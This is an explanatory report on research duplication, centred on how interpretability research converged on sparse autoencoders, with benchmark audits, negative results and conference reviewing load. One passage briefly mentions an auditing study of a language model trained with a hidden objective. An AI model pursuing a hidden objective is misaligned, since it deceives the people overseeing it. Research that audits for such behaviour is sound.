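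The formula also assumes that people can recognise a success. It is easy to tell whether a crystal has formed, but a small trial can appear to succeed by luck. With the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeming beneficial in any one trial. Among 100 such trials, the chance that at least one shows an apparent benefit is about 92 percent.

Adding teams can even reduce the chance of success if they need the same patients. Suppose a trial needs 3,000 patients to give a clear answer, and only 3,000 are available. One team could finish the trial, but if ten teams divided the patients equally, each would get 300 and none could answer the question without pooling their results. By July 2020, half of the 112 COVID-19 trials for which Janiaud and colleagues obtained detailed figures had recruited less than 15 percent of the people they needed.

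## Sparse autoencoders: how interpretability research converged on one technique

Anyone who pooled the aprotinin trials in 1992 could have seen that the drug reduced bleeding. In a younger field, researchers may be unable to pool results this way because they haven't yet agreed on what to measure. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, was in that position in 2024, when much of the field took up a technique called the sparse autoencoder (SAE). By March 2025, a leading team had decided to do less of this work and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it. The field's turn to SAEs may have been herding or a reasonable bet that failed.

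### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in a list is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list, called a direction. Few concepts are active at once, so the patterns rarely interfere with each other.

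An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and calculates a strength z for each of m features, most of which get a strength of zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d in those proportions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant that the SAE also learns. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible:

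‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE toward using fewer features at once.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards the single feature. It also makes that feature's strength slightly too low, 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

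Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 80 to 320 features active at a time.

An SAE is trained without labels for the concepts it should find. Researchers, or another language model, name each feature afterwards from the text that activates it. A linear probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples of one chosen property, so it can find only what somebody thought to look for. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks it explains much of the excitement about SAEs.

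### The rush, from 2023 to 2025

The online forum LessWrong lists an interim report from December 2022 in its index of posts on sparse autoencoders. Two papers applied the technique to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues posted theirs in September, and Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* on 5 October. Both studied small models and found features that people could recognise. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted an open replication of Anthropic's work 18 days after its release.

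Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time posts, 17 of them at Anthropic. A decision by one or two teams could therefore redirect a large part of the field.

In May 2024, Anthropic reported that the technique also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which covered GPT-4. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Newcomers could also browse features on Neuronpedia, a website that had launched in March.

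New variants appeared quickly. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites seven papers on such ways of enforcing sparsity, and others on offshoots such as transcoders, which approximate how one component of a model transforms its input.

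Nobody seems to have published a full count of sparse autoencoder papers by year. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It surveys 138 studies, of which 1 is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 (up to 12 October).

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. They selected the studies for a review and dated each by the version they cite, often a conference paper that came out months after the first public draft. The review therefore dates OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues a year late. As a result, the figures understate how much work people were doing in 2023 and 2024.

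Publication counts for the wider field are also small. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 Web of Science publications from 2022 that mentioned mechanistic interpretability, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. That database misses blog posts and most preprints, where much of the early SAE work appeared.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that a technique that would one day do important work should already do something simpler methods could not. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot.

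The team compared linear probes, which can draw on the whole activation, with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the linear probes to do well on familiar data but the SAE probes to outperform them on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

The team trained the probes on activations from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 examples. They then tested the probes on 1,014 examples similar to the training data and 3,850 that were unlike it. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

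The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, they fitted those examples and did well on other familiar data, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to outperform the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

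This was partly because the SAEs had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. It is less clear why the features themselves did poorly. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concept, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe may have combined many related ones.

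SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless examples well, which showed that the two sets differed in punctuation as well as intent. The team then removed such differences, so the linear probes could no longer rely on them either. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thought simpler methods could have found the same flaws.

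Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited known faults in SAE features and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They stopped prioritizing improvements to SAEs but kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

Smith and colleagues thought the large investment in SAEs had made most sense when the technique might have transformed the whole of interpretability, which they now considered unlikely. This was a claim about crowding rather than herding, since they did not say that researchers had copied one another.

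### SAEs with random parts

The usual measures of quality may have made SAEs look better than they were. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions never changed, and in another they could turn by at most about 37 degrees. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature.

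| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when that feature will be active. A partly random SAE scored almost as high as a fully trained one.

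The features in a partly random SAE may still be meaningful, because its directions have considerable room to learn. A direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures do not establish that an SAE has found the model's real concepts, which is a weaker claim than saying that SAEs find nothing.

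They also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, to test whether the SAEs would recover those directions. In the harder version of the test, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four reconstructed the data about equally well, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions.

In the paper's revised version, TopK did far better than the other three. It recovered 43 percent of the directions in the harder test and 99.9 percent when all directions were equally common, so not all SAEs fail this way. But Korznikov and colleagues had set every SAE to use the correct number of features, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 percent when it kept 20 features to 23.4 percent when it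 kept 50.

These results make the rush to invent variants look more like crowding. Much of that work tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features. Smith and colleagues had already called for much less work of this kind and more on the technique's basic limits.

### Potts's case that it was herding

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who works on interpretability, argues that researchers herded around sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in his notes to a satirical song about the field from June 2026. Potts dates the craze from late May 2024, when Anthropic demonstrated the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to 26 March 2025, when DeepMind's doubts about SAEs became public. During those ten months, people would say "mech interp" and mean only SAEs. Potts often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was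 conceivable.

In August 2024, Potts said publicly that the field had converged on SAEs before it had evidence, and that they had no record of successes that would justify neglecting the alternatives. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was striking, but Anthropic had not compared it with asking the model to talk about the bridge. The theory was also incomplete, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a good reconstruction does not identify the model's own concepts. Potts argues that researchers weighing all this rationally would have spread their work across several methods.

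*AxBench* (January 2025), a benchmark that Potts helped to write, compared SAEs with simple methods. It tests steering, which means changing a model's internal activity so that a chosen concept appears in its answers. SAEs did worse than the simple alternatives, and prompting worked best. Potts says that most such criticism had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs too, and that opinion then turned abruptly and went too far against them.

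Another interpretability researcher, agarriga, also thinks the reaction went too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga writes that the enthusiasts of 2023 and 2024 gave way to people who said SAEs don't work and implied that one should study something else.

Potts partly blames a lack of benchmarks. Two Anthropic researchers had argued that researchers in a field whose goals are still unsettled should be free to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts has some sympathy with this, since benchmarks can encourage people to keep refining old ideas. But without benchmarks, Potts argues, attention goes to groups that are already popular, and researchers have no way to show that an unfashionable method works well.

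Potts worked on both *AxBench* and rival methods, so is not a neutral observer, and the account of what junior researchers believed comes from memory rather than a survey. The dates also weaken the claim about outside criticism. DeepMind's post appeared two months after *AxBench* and cited its result as one reason for the change of direction, so at least one group of insiders took it seriously.

Some insiders had voiced doubts even earlier. At a workshop in late 2024, Nanda (2024) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders* to assess the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems. People who followed only the main announcements may have thought the change in March was more sudden than it was.

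### In defence of SAEs

Marks disputes what the probing test can show about SAEs. Marks argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understood, a probe using a few of those concepts might not handle unfamiliar data much better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the test examined whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative result would be a reason to expect less from interpretability in general rather than a fault of SAEs in particular.

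One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a small gap, but thought a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's argument makes the probing test weaker evidence about the quality of SAE features. It does less to justify the amount of work on SAEs, because people choosing a method need to know whether it is useful, regardless of why it is or isn't.

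Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues took a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, partly by relying on gender, and removed the features related to gender. They did this without examples that separated gender from occupation. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

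SAEs may also be useful for auditing. Marks and colleagues had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. SAEs were among the tools, but searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Smith and colleagues were also optimistic about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures in models, so researchers disagree less about this use than the argument about probing suggests.

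Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that the main use of SAEs is discovering unknown concepts, whatever their weaknesses in steering (reported in *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026). A linear probe for harmful intent doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which property to look for. But success at discovery is harder to measure than success at detection, so it is harder to say how many researchers this use justifies.

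A third defence responds directly to *AxBench*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that SAEs had done badly partly because their features had inaccurate labels. They relabelled the features using posts from 11 question-and-answer forums, where users had tagged each post by topic. For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags, and chose a suitable steering strength for each. The SAEs then did almost as well as LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights, but still did worse than prompting.

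This result answers the criticism that SAEs cannot steer, but the comparison favours them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics that SAE features matched well, whereas a user usually has a particular topic in mind. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from easier topics. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, and LoRA might have improved on these topics too. The method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of SAEs.

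SAEs still did much worse on another steering task, making a model answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that an SAE method scored 42.3, while a similar method that used the activations directly scored 84.5. The two methods worked on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### A herd or a bet that lost?

Whether SAE researchers were herding depends on what they knew when they started working on SAEs and what later changed their minds. The disappointing results do not show that they were, because a well-chosen research direction can still fail.

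The early entrants seem to have made a reasonable bet. They had a plausible theory, features that anyone could inspect, a quick replication and the chance of a very large gain. Later entrants also had a good practical reason to follow, because free SAEs and shared software made the method cheaper to use. Potts estimates that retraining the free Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing time.

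Potts's junior researchers fit the definition of herding much better, because someone who thinks only one method is possible has not weighed it against the others. But nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of people who joined in 2024 about the evidence they had seen, so it is impossible to say whether such researchers were typical.

Opinion could have reversed this quickly because researchers had been following one another in an information cascade, which a single blog post could overturn. But the post combined a detailed experiment with several other groups' negative results, which might have changed a rational reader's mind too. The source of the new evidence may also have mattered, because criticism from people with a strong reason to want SAEs to succeed is more informative than the same criticism from a rival.

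The delay in testing is a stronger point against the field. *AxBench* appeared about 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, though Potts says it took only a few months and little money to create. Suppose a comparison takes three people four months, or one person-year, and has a one-in-five chance of persuading ten researchers to spend the next year on something else. On average it redirects two person-years of work, so it is worth the time if the new work is at least 1.5 times as valuable as the old. Pursuing SAEs was reasonable, but it would have been more reasonable to test them sooner.

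On this evidence, the field was probably crowded by late 2024, when many people were refining a technique that had not yet beaten simple alternatives. Some later entrants were probably also herding, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

### SAE research in late 2026

Work on SAEs has continued, though with more modest aims. Anthropic moved towards transcoders and related methods in 2025, and DeepMind's team later changed its wider programme. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned linear probe. For controlling a model's output, they suggest first trying to steer its activations directly. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover concepts or reuse one set of features for many questions.

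New variants are still appearing. One by Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues outperformed both earlier SAEs and ordinary activations on one set of probing tests. They say that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections about probing, but their variant's gains were marginal on the tests behind those objections. They also acknowledge that methods trained on labelled examples are still better at steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests themselves.

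SAEs may also need less training than people assumed, but learning reliable features still takes a lot of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million, 50 million and 500 million activations. The SAEs trained on 5 million reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. For one common design, however, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29 percent of the features learned from 50 million.

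Attention in the survey appears to be moving from building SAEs to applying them. New dictionary designs were the main topic of 5 of the 18 studies from 2024 but 10 of the 66 from 2026. Over the same period, studies of speech, images and other media rose from none to 11.

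## Parallel work on sparse autoencoders: which repeats added evidence

Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) overlapped in at least four ways between 2023 and 2025. Two teams published the founding result within weeks of each other, Neel Nanda repeated it soon afterwards, many teams proposed small changes to the design, and several found that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods. The standard for repeated clinical trials favours repeats that reduce real doubt and have independent errors. By that standard, some of this work was very useful and some added little.

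### Two founding papers

The two founding papers were *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Both credited an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Cunningham's team had built directly on that report, while Bricken's team had been exploring sparse autoencoders as one of several approaches.

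The two studies asked the same question in different settings.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Public models with 6 and 24 layers | A model with one layer |
| Where they looked | The residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to | The neurons inside the layer |
| Activations used for training | About 10 million | 8 billion |
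| Encoder and decoder | Shared weights | Separate weights |

Each study supplied evidence that the other lacked. Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success with the neurons inside layers because many of their features never became active. Bricken's team succeeded there, using far more data and a routine that restarted dead features. But their model was tiny, with only one layer, and they pointed to Cunningham's results as a sign that the method could work on larger models.

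One of Cunningham's co-authors, in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, called the overlap a form of replication. That seems right for the basic claim that SAEs find features people can understand. If one team had been misled by a quirk of its own model or code, the other would probably have found something different.

The two teams could still have made the same mistake, because they used the same kind of training objective and both judged features by reading examples and by asking a language model to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues later found that partly random SAEs score almost as well on such descriptions as fully trained ones, which no one could have learned from the two teams' agreement.

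### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda repeated Anthropic's experiment with new code on a different, publicly available one-layer model. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Excluding features that were almost never active, six of the first eight examined seemed interpretable. The sample was small and informal, and Anthropic's researchers had given Nanda some advice on training, but the new code and different model made this a partly independent test.

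The replication also added evidence on a point where the founding papers differed. Cunningham's team had made the encoder and decoder share weights because they expected the best direction for detecting a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Nanda let the two directions differ and found a median similarity of only 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Nanda also found that about 60 percent of the features were active on fewer than one in 10,000 pieces of text, and that the encoder used almost the same direction for all of these rare features. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, learned that direction too, so Nanda guessed that it was a real property of the language model.

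Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered another explanation four months later, in which the sparsity penalty pushed these features towards inactivity before they learned to represent anything useful. Relying on a few weakly active neurons was an easy way to become inactive, so all the features ended up relying on the same ones. Anthropic had considered such features an obstacle to building larger dictionaries, so a better explanation of them had practical value. The repeat took very little effort and produced much more than a second team usually gets from confirming a result.

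### Many variants and a noisy benchmark

Papers proposing new SAE designs are not strictly duplicated work, because each tests a slightly different change. The risk is crowding, and how much each paper adds depends on whether anyone can tell a better SAE from a worse one. Researchers usually rely on *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of tests. David Chanin, who had helped to build one of those tests, audited six others in May 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

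Chanin first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as which examples a test uses. The variation in scores shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ before a single comparison is meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
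| Spurious correlation removal (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (50 features) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another. Running these checks on four SAEs took about 40 hours of processor time and $30 in fees, yet *SAEBench* had already been available for 14 months.

The last two tests in the table also failed in more basic ways. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It then deletes the features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training continued, as if training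 made an SAE worse.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the trained ones. Its correlation fell to −0.10 in one variation of the artificial data.

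The part of the audit most relevant to design papers compared nearly identical SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of one design, differing in a single setting, three times each from different random starts. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, not tests of whether the features are meaningful.

On nine scores, a different version won for each of the three random starts. Choosing among four versions at random would give three different winners about 38 percent of the time, so Chanin treats the nine as an illustration of the noise rather than as separate evidence of it.

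The four versions may also have been about equally good, in which case a fair test should have trouble ranking them. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed a great deal, the tests' rankings were moderately correlated, at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.08 for the similar ones. *SAEBench* can probably detect a large improvement, but most design papers offer small ones.

Suppose 40 teams each try one change to an SAE and measure the result with a noisy test. Ten of the changes raise the true score by 0.01, and the other 30 have no effect. Each team scores the old SAE and the new one once, and publishes if the new one scores at least 0.005 higher.

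| Typical random error in a score | Real improvements published | Useless changes published | Share of papers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 31% |
| 0.002 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 89% |

The larger error is close to that of targeted probe perturbation, and the smaller one matches that of the best probing test. With the noisy test, the teams produce about 19 papers, but a published change is only slightly more likely to work than one picked at random from the original 40 (31 percent against 25). A later team that adopts five of the published changes will probably get one or two that help. A team could make the noisy test as precise as the better one by averaging 100 runs, but switching tests would take far less compute.

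Publishing more papers does not solve this. The aprotinin trials all tested the same drug, so statisticians could pool them. They cannot pool forty papers about forty different changes, so the errors in each paper remain.

Some new designs did address a known fault. Smith and colleagues praised Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, for reducing feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should also cover. Smith and colleagues recommended projects like this, in which researchers pick one problem, work out its cause and check that a change has reduced it.

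### Four negative results

Smith and colleagues reported a negative result on detecting harmful intent and cited three others: one on probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, one on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) by Farrell and colleagues, and one on steering by Wu and colleagues, in *AxBench*.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that no single negative result was a strong reason to change one's mind about SAEs, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited them and a team might have chosen a bad one. The lack of clear successes worried them more than any one failure, because if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have found it so hard to come up with tasks where SAEs clearly won.

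Suppose someone starts with even odds that SAEs are a breakthrough, and that each negative result is twice as likely if they are not. Each independent negative result then doubles the odds against a breakthrough, so after four the odds are 16 to 1 against.

| Independent negative results | Chance that SAEs are a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |

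If one shared flaw produced all four results, they count as a single result, and the chance is still 33 percent. Smith and colleagues examined one possible shared flaw. Google DeepMind had trained its free SAEs for chat models on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, not on real conversations, and any other team using those SAEs would have had the same problem. Training on conversations closed only about half of the gap, so this flaw cannot fully explain the DeepMind result.

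However, the four results were not fully independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, and both studies were about probing. Counting those two as one leaves three results and an 11 percent chance.

The steering result is also open to challenge. *CE-Bench* (2025), another SAE benchmark, cites Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. A reader convinced by that paper might drop the steering result too, which would raise the chance to 20 percent.

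The assumption that each result is twice as likely without a breakthrough is only for illustration. If the factor were 1.5, four independent results would leave a 16 percent chance of a breakthrough. Positive results should also count, and Smith and colleagues mentioned a few, including unlearning in image generators and suggesting hypotheses about collections of text. A technique can be useful without being a breakthrough, so even a 6 percent chance would not be a reason to abandon SAEs.

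Even with these reservations, the negative results added more evidence than a similar number of design papers would have, because they all tested whether SAEs beat simpler methods, and did so on different tasks. A fifth result would have added much less, lowering the chance by only three percentage points.

### Rediscovering older methods

Researchers can also repeat work they have never heard of. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, and had a popular workshop by 2018. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision, attracted many people worried about AI safety, and turned to language models in 2021.

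NLP researchers complained that newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing known methods and overlooking better ones. Each community had trouble seeing the other's work. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw them. Reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

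SAEs belong to a much older line of work called sparse coding, which describes data using a few elements from a large set. In 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that the visual cortex might work this way. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites papers from 2011 and 2014 on SAEs trained on images. The SAE in the 2014 paper, by Makhzani and Frey, already kept only the strongest features, as TopK SAEs do. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on sparse encoding in NLP from 2018 to 2023. In the earliest, Subramanian and colleagues used an SAE to analyse word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

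Both of the 2023 papers that started the SAE boom cite earlier work on sparse coding, and Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before settling on SAEs. They wanted a method that could handle billions of examples, and they worried that a more powerful one might recover patterns that the language model itself could not use. This was an informed adaptation of an old method, so the complaint about reinvention probably fits some later entrants better.

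Researchers who overlook older work may have to relearn its lessons. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which showed the importance of comparing results with a random baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions, but a more demanding comparison, with partly random SAEs, did not appear until Korznikov and colleagues published theirs in 2026.

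Nobody has measured how much work the newcomers repeated. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely mainly on social media posts by a few researchers, and both come from the NLP side. They credit the newcomers with much of the field's energy, resources and popularity. Some of the newcomers' findings were new to everyone, such as how pairs of components called induction heads help a model continue a repeated pattern.

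Redoing earlier work can also be worthwhile when circumstances have changed. Training an SAE on 8 billion activations from a language model is a different experiment from training one on word embeddings, and a method that was once impractical may work with more data and computing power. Rediscovery can be good evidence, because two groups that don't know about each other are less likely to make the same errors. But nobody can use that evidence until someone compares the two results, which takes the same search of older papers that might have prevented the repeat.

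## Machine learning conferences and arXiv: submissions outgrow reviewers

Errors in a paper and overlaps with older work usually go unnoticed until somebody reads it closely. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, where three or four volunteers review each submission. Most of these reviewers are also authors, and the time they spend reviewing one paper is not available for another.

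### How fast submissions have grown

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 submissions for 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

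| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per 100 reviewers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 20,518 | 105 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 108 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 138 | 26.6% |

ICLR counted 76,139 reviews in 2026, or just over four per reviewer. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), citing Nature, reports that each reviewer had two weeks to review five papers.

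The figures for ICLR 2027 are unofficial and less certain. In October, Hiemstra (2026) gave a total of 60,000 and shared a post in which Denny Zhou said that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. The table in Zhou's post ends at 55,972. Since ICLR's own count for 2026 was 19,525, the 55,972 is probably the combined total for 2013 to 2026, which would make it a minimum for 2027. If 60,000 is right, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers, three times as many as in 2026, to keep the workload per reviewer the same.

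Submissions to arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as computer science, are also growing faster. They doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

### What acceptance tells a reader

Suppose reviewers accept 70 percent of strong papers and 20 percent of weak ones. If a conference's submissions grow from 1,000 to 2,000 but only 100 are strong in both cases, strong papers' share of submissions falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

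| | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 submissions | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 2,000 submissions, equally good reviewing | 70 | 380 | 16% |
| 2,000 submissions, worse reviewing | 60 | 475 | 11% |

Reviewers are equally accurate in the first two rows. In both, acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is strong by 3.5 (70 divided by 20), but those odds start lower in the second row. Someone looking for the 70 strong papers must therefore search through 450 accepted papers instead of 250.

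The third row adds the effect of overload, with hurried reviewers accepting 60 percent of strong papers and 25 percent of weak ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is strong by only 2.4. More weak submissions and worse reviewing can therefore each make acceptance less informative, and both can happen at once.

Acceptance rates are weak evidence about either problem, because a conference that always accepts about a quarter of its submissions will do so whatever their quality. Nobody has measured the true share of strong papers, and that share could hold steady if a growing field attracts enough good work.

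The NeurIPS chairs say reviewing gets noisier as a conference grows, partly because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers. New topics also become popular before there are enough experts to judge them. In 2025 the chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private. These explanations fit the fall in reviewers' stated confidence that Lu and colleagues found, but neither source measures whether decisions got worse.

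### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees to test how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Arbuzov and colleagues summarise the results. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. This was much better than chance, since two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about three-quarters of their choices. The committees agreed less on which papers to select for special presentation. In 2021 each chose between 25 and 29, and only 3 were the same.

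Disagreement on this scale predates the recent surge in submissions, and it was about the same in 2021 as in 2014, although the conference had grown a great deal. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that growth damages reviewing. They also don't measure how consistent decisions were in 2026, when NeurIPS received more than three times as many papers as in 2021.

More reviews per paper would help, but they would take much more of reviewers' time. In a simulation fitted to the two experiments, Arbuzov and colleagues found that three reviewers accept 74 percent of papers ranked between the top 3 and top 10 percent, while eight would accept 90 percent. If a review takes two hours, eight reviews take 16 hours per submission instead of 6. At that rate, three reviews for each 2026 submission already took about 184,000 hours in total. The simulation defines a good paper as one that readers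 tend to agree is good, so it cannot detect mistakes that all reviewers share.

### Machine-written papers and reviews

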